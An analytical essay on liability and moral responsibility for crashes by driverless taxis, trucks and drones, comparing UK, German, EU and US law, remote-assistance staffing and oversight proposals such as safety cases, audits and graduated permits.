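Suppose a driverless taxi meets temporary barriers beside a cycle lane at night and sends a query to a remote assistant employed by the taxi company. The assistant wrongly confirms that the cycle lane is closed, and the taxi pulls into it and hits a cyclist. Her losses come to 200,000 in the local currency, and a court would put 20 percent of the blame on her because she was riding without lights. A Waymo in Austin has already passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, though nobody was hurt.

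| Rules | Who owes her money | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| UK 2018 Act | The taxi's insurer | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself |
| German road traffic law | The taxi's keeper, and its insurer | The taxi's operation injured her |
| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer | A defect caused her injury, with help from presumptions |
| US state law | Anyone she proves negligent, or the maker of a defective product | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused her injury |

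### The UK: the insurer pays, then tries to recover

The insurer's duty comes from the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* and applies if the taxi is on the government's list. The cyclist must show that the taxi at least partly caused the accident, but not that the assistant was careless or the software defective. Causation is easy to show here, but it could be disputed if, say, a cyclist rode into a stopped taxi.

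She must also show that the taxi was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. A taxi that sends an occasional question should meet this test. If company staff had been steering it remotely, as Tesla's sometimes do at low speed, she would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim instead.

The same would be true if one of Uber and Wayve's current cars hit her. The government's *Code of Practice* on complex trials states that a trial vehicle that requires monitoring does not meet the definition of "driving itself". She would have to prove that the driver was negligent, but the driver's motor insurance should then cover the claim.

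If the cyclist is 20 percent to blame, the driverless taxi's insurer pays £160,000. The 2018 Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault, so the court can weigh that behaviour against the cyclist's carelessness.

Once a judgment or enforceable settlement has fixed that amount, the insurer can claim it back from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist. The insurer has to prove that they were liable, which the cyclist did not have to do. It could argue that the assistant was negligent and that the taxi company is responsible for its employee. But insurers normally cannot sue a customer for a loss that the customer's own policy covers. If the taxi company bought the policy, the insurer would probably have to recover the money through higher premiums.

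The insurer could also pursue a separate software maker. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is hard to apply to a car whose software changes every few weeks. A producer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so the Act may not cover a fault introduced by a later update.

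To win either claim, the insurer needs the taxi's question, the assistant's answer and the sensor data. Without them, it cannot tell whether the assistant made an obvious mistake or the taxi sent a misleading picture. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an update for insurers, describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant unresolved issues. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government has also decided that explainability does not need its own safety principle. The cyclist keeps her compensation even if the insurer recovers nothing.

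Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the government could also fine the self-driving entity if the taxi broke a traffic law, unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules "wholly caused" the offence. That exception would not apply if the taxi should have detected the cyclist despite the assistant's wrong answer. The rule gives software makers a reason to build cars that check what assistants tell them.

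### Germany: the keeper and the technical supervisor

In Germany the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it at its own expense, is liable when the vehicle's operation injures somebody. The cyclist does not have to prove fault and can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper can avoid liability only in narrow cases, chiefly force majeure (an extraordinary outside event). As in the UK, the cyclist's own carelessness reduces the payment to €160,000.

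Germany has applied this rule to ordinary cars for generations, so it did not need a separate compensation system for driverless ones. It did raise the limit on what a keeper owes without fault. For injuries and deaths in one accident, the limit is €10 million if an automated driving function was in use and €5 million for an ordinary vehicle.

A 2021 law on autonomous driving also requires the keeper to provide a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can remotely switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle continuously. If a vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must send the supervisor possible manoeuvres and enough information to judge them. The vehicle must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must instead bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

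If the assistant in the example was the technical supervisor, the crash suggests that the supervisor approved an unsafe manoeuvre and that the taxi failed to reject it. The cyclist does not need to work out which failure mattered more, because the keeper owes her compensation either way. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. The insurer can later pursue the manufacturer if it thinks the software should have stopped the taxi.

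### The EU: software as a product

EU member states must apply the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) to products first sold or used from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software and also covers companies that build products for their own use, so a developer that runs its own taxis can be liable even if it has never sold one.

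The cyclist would claim against the manufacturer. She must prove that the taxi was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later software update, as long as it still controls the updates.

She does not have the taxi's records, but under the directive a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court limits the order to what is necessary and protects trade secrets. She would want the video sent to the assistant, the exact wording of the question and evidence of why the software entered the lane.

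The court must presume that the taxi was defective in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose;
- the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant and she shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence, so an accident alone does not guarantee her compensation.

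The assistant's mistake complicates the case because the directive covers products, not human services. However, the directive treats some digital services as part of a product if the product cannot perform a function without them. Courts will have to decide whether a person answering questions at a desk is such a service. The cyclist could more safely argue that the taxi was defective because it relied on an answer it could have checked. If she wins, the manufacturer owes the full €160,000, even though the assistant also contributed, but it can then seek a share from the assistant's employer.

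In Germany she would have this claim as well as the one against the keeper. She would usually have little reason to use it, but the keeper's insurer could take over her rights and benefit from the same disclosure rules.

### US states: finding someone at fault

In most American states, the cyclist would start with a negligence claim. She would have to prove that the assistant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. A wrong answer would not be enough to prove carelessness. If the video was blurred and the barriers appeared to cross the cycle lane, a jury might find that a reasonable assistant could have made the same mistake.

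If the assistant was negligent in the course of the job, the employer is normally liable. The cyclist's claim is harder if the assistant works for an outside contractor, since the taxi company may say that the contractor is responsible. The cyclist could reply that the taxi company was itself negligent, for instance by giving assistants poor training, an unclear screen or too many vehicles.

She could also argue that the taxi had a defective design. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as one requiring a second assistant to confirm that a cycle lane is closed. A company that built the taxi and operates it may reply that product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and that it supplied only a ride. Courts have not settled how far this argument protects robotaxi companies.

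Proving a software defect is expensive. An expert may need the same software version, map and sensor data to reproduce the taxi's decision, and the company controls all of them. If a neural network misread the barriers, there may be no single faulty line of code. American courts let claimants demand extensive evidence before trial, so the company cannot simply refuse to hand over its records. But if specialists cost $150,000, a lawyer may turn down a claim worth $160,000. A company facing bad publicity may settle anyway, as Uber and Cruise did after their crashes.

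Riding without lights could also leave the cyclist with no compensation in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina or Virginia, which generally bar a claim if the injured person was even slightly at fault. In California she would still recover 80 percent of her damages.

California requires companies with driverless cars to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. An injured person who wins a claim is therefore likely to be paid, but she must still prove fault or a defect.

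### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, under a state law passed in 2024, police can give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV.

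The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can investigate and can restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway service. For a large company, this threat matters much more than a fine of a few hundred dollars per offence. But the DMV has to decide to act, whereas a fine would be automatic.

Publishing the number of notices per million miles for each company would make the system more useful. A rising rate could reveal a bad software release before it hurt anyone, although police would still miss most violations. A notice would not require anyone to compensate the cyclist in the example, although the traffic violation might help her prove negligence.

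### The case for strict liability

Strict liability means having to pay for harm even without proof that anyone was careless. In Germany the vehicle's keeper faces it, and British insurers face something close to it. The main argument for it is that an injured cyclist should not have to pay for an investigation into software she did not choose to use. A taxi company can spread the cost of her injuries over millions of rides, while she may lose her income for a year.

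The other argument concerns safety. Suppose a software fix would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent ten crashes a year, each causing $300,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the company saves $3 million in compensation by making the fix. If victims have to prove fault and succeed only half the time, it saves $1.5 million. It would then be cheaper for the company to leave the software unfixed, even though the fix would prevent $3 million of harm.

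Strict liability can also affect how much a company drives. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a business little reason to reduce a dangerous activity once the business takes reasonable care. A taxi company that pays for every crash it causes has a reason to keep its cars parked in heavy snow, when even careful driving is risky.

Britain's system provides this incentive less reliably than Germany's. The insurer compensates the cyclist, but the software maker pays only if the insurer proves a claim against it. A large taxi fleet's operator will still bear some of the cost, because insurers can base its premiums on its own crashes. Owners of private cars pay the premiums, but the manufacturer writes the software. Insurers could charge more for models that perform badly, though a successful claim would give the manufacturer a more direct incentive.

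### Cost, innovation and the victim's own fault

Strict liability could make rides more expensive. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo paid an average of $100,000 for each, the cost would be 6.7 cents a mile, or about 34 cents on a five-mile ride. The cost would probably be lower at the same average payment, because other drivers cause many of these crashes. Under a negligence rule, victims, their families and health insurers pay more of the cost of injuries.

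The objection about innovation is stronger for small companies. A start-up whose cars have driven few miles may face high premiums because insurers cannot tell how safe they are, and without cover, one catastrophic crash could bankrupt it. Germany's cap on liability reduces this risk, though a severely injured person might then have to prove fault to recover damages above the cap. Insurers can also lower premiums as a company builds a safe record, which rewards innovation that prevents crashes.

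Britain holds driverless cars to a stricter liability rule than human drivers, and a related complaint is that this could discourage people from switching to a safer form of transport. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers injure ten cyclists, and eight can claim compensation because the driver was clearly negligent. If driverless cars injure two and both can claim, the total paid is still far lower. The stricter rule would matter only if driverless cars were not much safer, and then there would be less reason to encourage them. Germany avoids the problem by applying the same keeper's liability to both kinds of car.

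In its usual form, strict liability does not reward careless victims, contrary to another claim by critics, because the British, German and EU rules all reduce compensation for the victim's own fault. Few people would cycle without lights just because an insurer might compensate them for an injury. The main drawback of these reductions is that they bring back some of the arguments about blame that strict liability was supposed to avoid. In those arguments, the company has the sensor recordings, while the cyclist may remember nothing.

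France keeps most of these arguments out of court. Under a 1985 law, a cyclist or pedestrian injured by a motor vehicle generally receives full compensation unless their fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. The law gives even stronger protection to children, older people and people with severe disabilities. The cyclist in the example would receive the whole €200,000 under this law, but other motorists or passengers would pay for the part of her loss due to her missing lights.

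## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine ways of overseeing a vehicle or drone, from an employee watching one car to a law that holds companies responsible for whole fleets.

| Case | Who watches | Vehicles per person on duty | Who can intervene, and how fast | Who bears legal responsibility | Who can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Safety driver, continuously | 1 | Safety driver, within a few seconds if attentive | Safety driver convicted; Uber settled | Uber; Arizona |
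| Tesla driver assistance | Owner, continuously | 1 | Owner, within a few seconds if attentive | Driver and Tesla, in the Florida verdict | Tesla; NHTSA, through a recall |
| Tesla taxi with no employee aboard | Remote staff, on request | Not disclosed | Remote staff; response time not disclosed | Probably Tesla | Tesla; NHTSA, through a recall |
| Cruise taxi, 2023 | Remote assistants, on request | 15 to 20 | Remote assistants, connected in about 5 seconds | Cruise | Cruise; California DMV |
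| Waymo taxi | Remote assistants, on request | About 43 | Assistants advise, usually in seconds | Waymo, if a victim proves fault or a defect | Waymo; California DMV, in that state |
| Aurora truck | Remote assistants, on request | Not disclosed | Assistants advise; response time not disclosed | Aurora or the haulier, depending on the contract | Aurora; federal regulators |
| Delivery drone under the proposed US rule | Flight coordinator, if the operation needs one | No fixed limit | Coordinator, by simple commands | Company | Company; FAA |
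| Armed drone in Ukraine | Operator, while the link works | About 1 to 3, unverified | Operator, while the link works | Operator, commander and state | The army using it |
| Vehicle under the UK's 2024 Act | Licensed operator, if nobody is in charge on board | No ratio in the Act | Operator, or a user-in-charge after an alert | Self-driving entity and operator; insurer pays first | The companies; transport secretary |

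Some of the missing information concerns accidents. Senator Markey asked seven developers to describe any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported none. In their published replies, Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February 2026, five weeks after one of its remote agents gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. The NTSB described that mistake in a report two weeks after the letter.

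### From one car to a whole fleet

A safety driver or a Tesla owner has to watch one car constantly, whereas remote assistants at Waymo and Aurora look at a vehicle only when it requests help. People who don't watch individual journeys do much of the work that keeps such a fleet safe. They decide where and in what weather the vehicles may run, and study records for mistakes. When a May Mobility assistant handles a request badly, for example, the company builds a simulation of the event for training. Motional says it can use the paths its assistants suggest to train its software, so that its cars need less help.

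This change is far from complete, since Tesla owners and the drivers of Uber and Wayve's London taxis still have to watch the road.

Intervention has also moved from the single vehicle to the fleet. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks, and California took all of the company's driverless cars off its freeways with one order. Such measures can prevent later accidents, but in the last seconds before a crash, a vehicle with nobody aboard has only its automatic response.

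Errors are now more likely to affect many vehicles at once, because the vehicles share software. If 3,000 human drivers reach badly marked road closures and 1 percent misread them, about 30 go wrong each time. If 3,000 driverless vehicles run the same software, and each release has a 1 percent chance of misreading such closures, the long-run average is the same. But 99 releases in 100 cause no errors, and the other sends all 3,000 vehicles into closed roads, so a company could have an excellent record for years before the faulty release.

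Shared faults, such as Uber's braking delay, also existed when people were watching. Removing the driver removes a separate, though unreliable, check on the software. Some errors, such as the Waymo agent's wrong answer, still affect only one car.

Legal responsibility has tended to move from individuals to companies. Arizona convicted Vasquez, a Florida jury divided the fault between a driver and Tesla, and federal prosecutors charged Cruise. The UK Act and the proposed US drone rule both put the main duties on companies, though each also provides for an individual who could be blamed.

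Armed drones are the main exception. War-crimes law still depends on finding an operator or commander guilty, an American court has protected weapons makers from claims over combat, and victims can rarely get compensation from a state.

### Whether removing people removes human error

Waymo told Markey that its system is designed to make roads safer by "eliminating human errors—such as distraction, fatigue, and impairment". The claim is right about errors made by the person behind the wheel. Waymo's injury crash rate on city streets is about 80 percent below that of human drivers.

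The companies' letters show that they still worry about intoxication, fatigue and distraction among their remote staff. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps their phones out of reach. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive staff. A tired assistant is much less dangerous than a tired driver because the vehicle keeps driving itself, but these precautions suggest that an assistant's mistakes can still cause harm.

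Designers made many of the most serious errors in these cases. Engineers at Uber chose to delay emergency braking, those at Cruise programmed the car to pull over without ensuring that nobody was underneath, and those at Amazon relied on one type of sensor to detect that a drone had landed.

Trolley problems ask whom a car should hit if it must hit somebody. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, doubts that they offer anything new to the people who program vehicles. The cases support this view, since none of the road accidents resulted from a choice between victims. The software either misjudged where somebody was or gave priority to the wrong rule.

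Managers made other errors. At Uber they took the second employee out of the car, and at Cruise they failed to make sure that regulators knew about the dragging. Waymo's managers kept its cars running at school times in Austin while violations continued.

Taking people out also removes some of the corrections they used to make, as the Cruise dragging showed.

Automation removes most driver errors but makes the errors of designers, remote staff and managers matter more. On city streets, this has probably made driving safer overall, because the errors it removed were much more common. There is too little evidence to say the same of freeways, trucks or delivery drones.

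### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the driver has gone and the software makes a harmful mistake, it may seem that nobody deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument for this conclusion. It has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
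2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker cannot predict what it will do.
3. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it knows more than they do, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of office lifts that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this delay, and this way of learning guarantees some mistakes. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He also thinks society has become too dependent on such machines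 to give them up.

Sparrow (2007) made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they no longer control its choices, just as parents do not control children who have left home. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer.

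Sparrow adds a premise from the ethics of war, that somebody must be able to answer for each death. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

### Testing the premises

The premise about learning fits these cases badly. Nothing in the accounts of the Uber, Cruise or Waymo incidents suggests that a car learned a dangerous habit on the road. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a specific software release, and says it validates the system in every release cycle. Engineers cannot predict everything a neural network will do, but they have a good deal of control because they can test a release, limit where it runs and withdraw it.

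Matthias's premise about supervision is closer to the facts. He remarks that if every machine could have a human expert in charge of it, nobody would need the machine, which is also why companies want fewer people watching. But cost is a poor excuse for reducing supervision, because a manager who decides that a second employee is too expensive has made a choice and can answer for it. The premise is stronger where speed makes supervision impossible, as when Amazon's drone fell from 217 feet. Even then, the people who designed the automatic response and those who approved it for flight had time to think about it beforehand.

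The premise about control is too strong. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend has no control over whether a car is coming, but is responsible for taking the risk. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, reports a similar argument by the philosopher Peter Königs, who calls the gap a "philosophical mirage" because harm from AI comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that people can properly regard AI systems as objects, as they would a car that breaks down, without weakening how they hold one another responsible.

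Königs's answer is a little too simple, since a careful company can also cause harm. But when nobody has been careless, the harm looks like an ordinary accident. Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes blames nobody for an accident and shares the cost.

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, distinguishes a responsibility gap from an accident in a way that *Responsibility Gaps* finds plausible. There is a gap if something with a minimal capacity to act does harm and nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible. The Cruise dragging comes closest to meeting this definition. A human who drove on with a woman under the car would be responsible, and no engineer intended the taxi to do so. However, engineers had decided what the taxi should do after a collision, and having it wait briefly for remote staff, as Koopman recommends, would have had little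 downside. If they should have foreseen the danger, somebody was responsible and there was no gap.

However, "somebody" may mean dozens of people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies and bureaucracies can make blame hard to assign even without machine learning. A voting puzzle in *Responsibility Gaps*, adapted here to taxis, shows how. Three managers will launch a driverless service only if separate majorities find the sensors ready, the software ready and the remote staffing adequate. Each manager doubts a different item, so each would vote against the launch as a whole. But every item passes by two votes to one, so the service launches.

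Sparrow's argument applies to few of the drones described in Ukraine. He accepts that a weapon raises no new ethical question if it merely pursues its target, as a drone does when it follows a tank its operator chose. A drone that searches an approved area is closer to his example, because the operator may never see what it attacks. But the commander still chooses the area, the time and the software, and accepts the risk of error much as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, but the aircraft he imagines acts on something like its own beliefs and desires, and no public evidence suggests that these drones do.

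He was more accurate about the pressure on human approval. In 2007 he expected approval to solve the problem only for a time, because enemies would attack the communication link and fighting would become too fast for people. Jamming in Ukraine has already given armies a reason to let drones finish an attack on their own.

### Can someone volunteer to take the blame?

Some philosophers would prevent a responsibility gap by settling in advance who is responsible. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) argues that the military chain of command can do this. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) suggests that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. A British company may have to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information, which would be a limited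 version of this idea because a nominee who can prove they took proper care is not guilty.

*Responsibility Gaps* presents Maximilian Kiener's objection that a commander or chief executive cannot close a responsibility gap by accepting the blame. If they already deserved it, there was no gap, and if they do not deserve it, the gap remains. The objection is persuasive about blame, but an innocent person can still pay compensation or explain what happened, and victims may need those more.

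John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth leaving open, because handing a tragic choice to a machine spares a person from making it. His argument has little bearing on the road and delivery cases, where nobody faced such a choice. It is worrying in war, because the burden of deciding to kill may be one reason soldiers hesitate.

### Blame, compensation and explanation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that a gap in one need not be a gap in the others. They distinguish deserved blame, the everyday duty to explain one's actions to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to citizens, and "active responsibility", the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Compensation should be treated separately, because the law can require it of someone who did nothing wrong.

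Compensating the victim is also the easiest of these duties to secure. Under strict liability, or Britain's rule that the insurer pays first, the victim is paid even if nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule settles the matter. They are right that engineers do not become more careful just because victims are paid, and that a victim can be paid without learning what went wrong. Still, an injured cyclist who cannot work has good reason to want the payment first.

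Blame is harder to assign fairly. Prosecutors may put all of it on the nearest employee, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", or it may spread over so many people that none of them feels it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always avoid blame will have less reason to work safely. Uber had a gap in active responsibility before the Tempe crash, and a regulator could have found the weaknesses in the company's supervision before anyone was hurt.

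The duty to explain depends on records, and these machines produce better ones than drivers do. Interiano wrote that Aurora records every remote assistance session under the assistant's own user ID, and Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car. In most of the road cases, the company could have explained what happened but disclosed too little or too late, as Cruise did with the dragging and Tesla did with its crash descriptions.

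Explanations are scarcest for armed drones. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. An army that keeps its video and flight data secret denies them both answers, whether a pilot or software guided the drone.

### Oversight without a person on board

Putting an employee in every vehicle would use up most of the saving in labour, so regulators and critics have proposed other checks. One is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Another is a graduated permit, which lets a company expand in stages, for instance from cars with safety drivers to a few empty cars and then to a paid service.

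| Proposal | Failure it might have caught | Failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Published assistance rates | Cruise's heavy use of remote staff | Uber's braking delay |
| Staffing rules | Uber's move to one employee per car; Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco power cut | Amazon's drones switching off their motors in rain |
| Independent audits | Uber's failure to review recordings of safety drivers | The Waymo agent's wrong answer about the school bus |
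| Safety cases | Uber's braking delay; Cruise's choice to pull over | Waymo's school-bus fault, if nobody revised the case for the new release |
| Graduated permits | Some of Waymo's entries into freeway work zones | The Cruise dragging, which happened after the company had reached paid service |

Publishing assistance rates would take companies little effort, since Waymo said in its letter that it already tracks requests by city and time of day. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants the figures made public, and a regulator could make them comparable by defining what counts as a request. The regulator should also ask for the longest waits and the share of wrong answers, because an average rate would not have predicted the San Francisco backlog and does not measure the quality of the help.

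A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles is easy to enforce but may count people who aren't qualified to help. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty, but far fewer may be certified for a particular problem. A better rule would set a maximum waiting time and make companies prove they can meet it when hundreds of vehicles need help at once. A company short of staff could then take vehicles off the road, as Zoox says it does.

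Audits can find missing training or supervision, but they are likely to miss rare mistakes. TÜV SÜD's auditors spent several days at a Waymo remote assistance centre, and Waymo announced the result in November 2025. The power cut followed in December and the wrong answer about the school bus in January, though neither event proves the audit wrong. If agents give one wrong answer in 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 answers has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a mistake, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Auditors should therefore use the company's full logs as well as visiting.

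A safety case looks most promising for the worst design errors, because the company must write down what it is relying on. Uber would have had to argue that a safety driver could take over during a one-second delay without an alert, and Cruise would have had to argue that its car would not drive away with somebody underneath. An independent reviewer would have had good reason to reject either argument. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to match automated systems to human reasons and abilities, and a safety case is a natural place to check that they have. But a company can write a persuasive case that omits a hazard it has not thought of, and each important software release may make the old evidence out of date.

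Graduated permits limit the damage from faults that nobody has found, but they are less good at finding those faults. If a fault appears once in a million miles, a trial of 250,000 miles has only a 22 percent chance of revealing it, while a fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter it about four times a week. A regulator should therefore be able to move a company back a stage as well as forward. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

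These checks work best in combination. A company should have to present a safety case before it removes the person on board, then expand in stages while it publishes its assistance and crash data. Staffing rules matter most for vehicles that block roads, and drones that cannot land safely, when no remote operator responds. The regulator also needs the power to stop the fleet, because an audit achieves little if the company can ignore it.

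None of this transfers easily to armed drones. The American review of autonomous weapons partly resembles a safety case and a permit, but outsiders cannot tell how strict it is, and no outside regulator can ground an army's drones.
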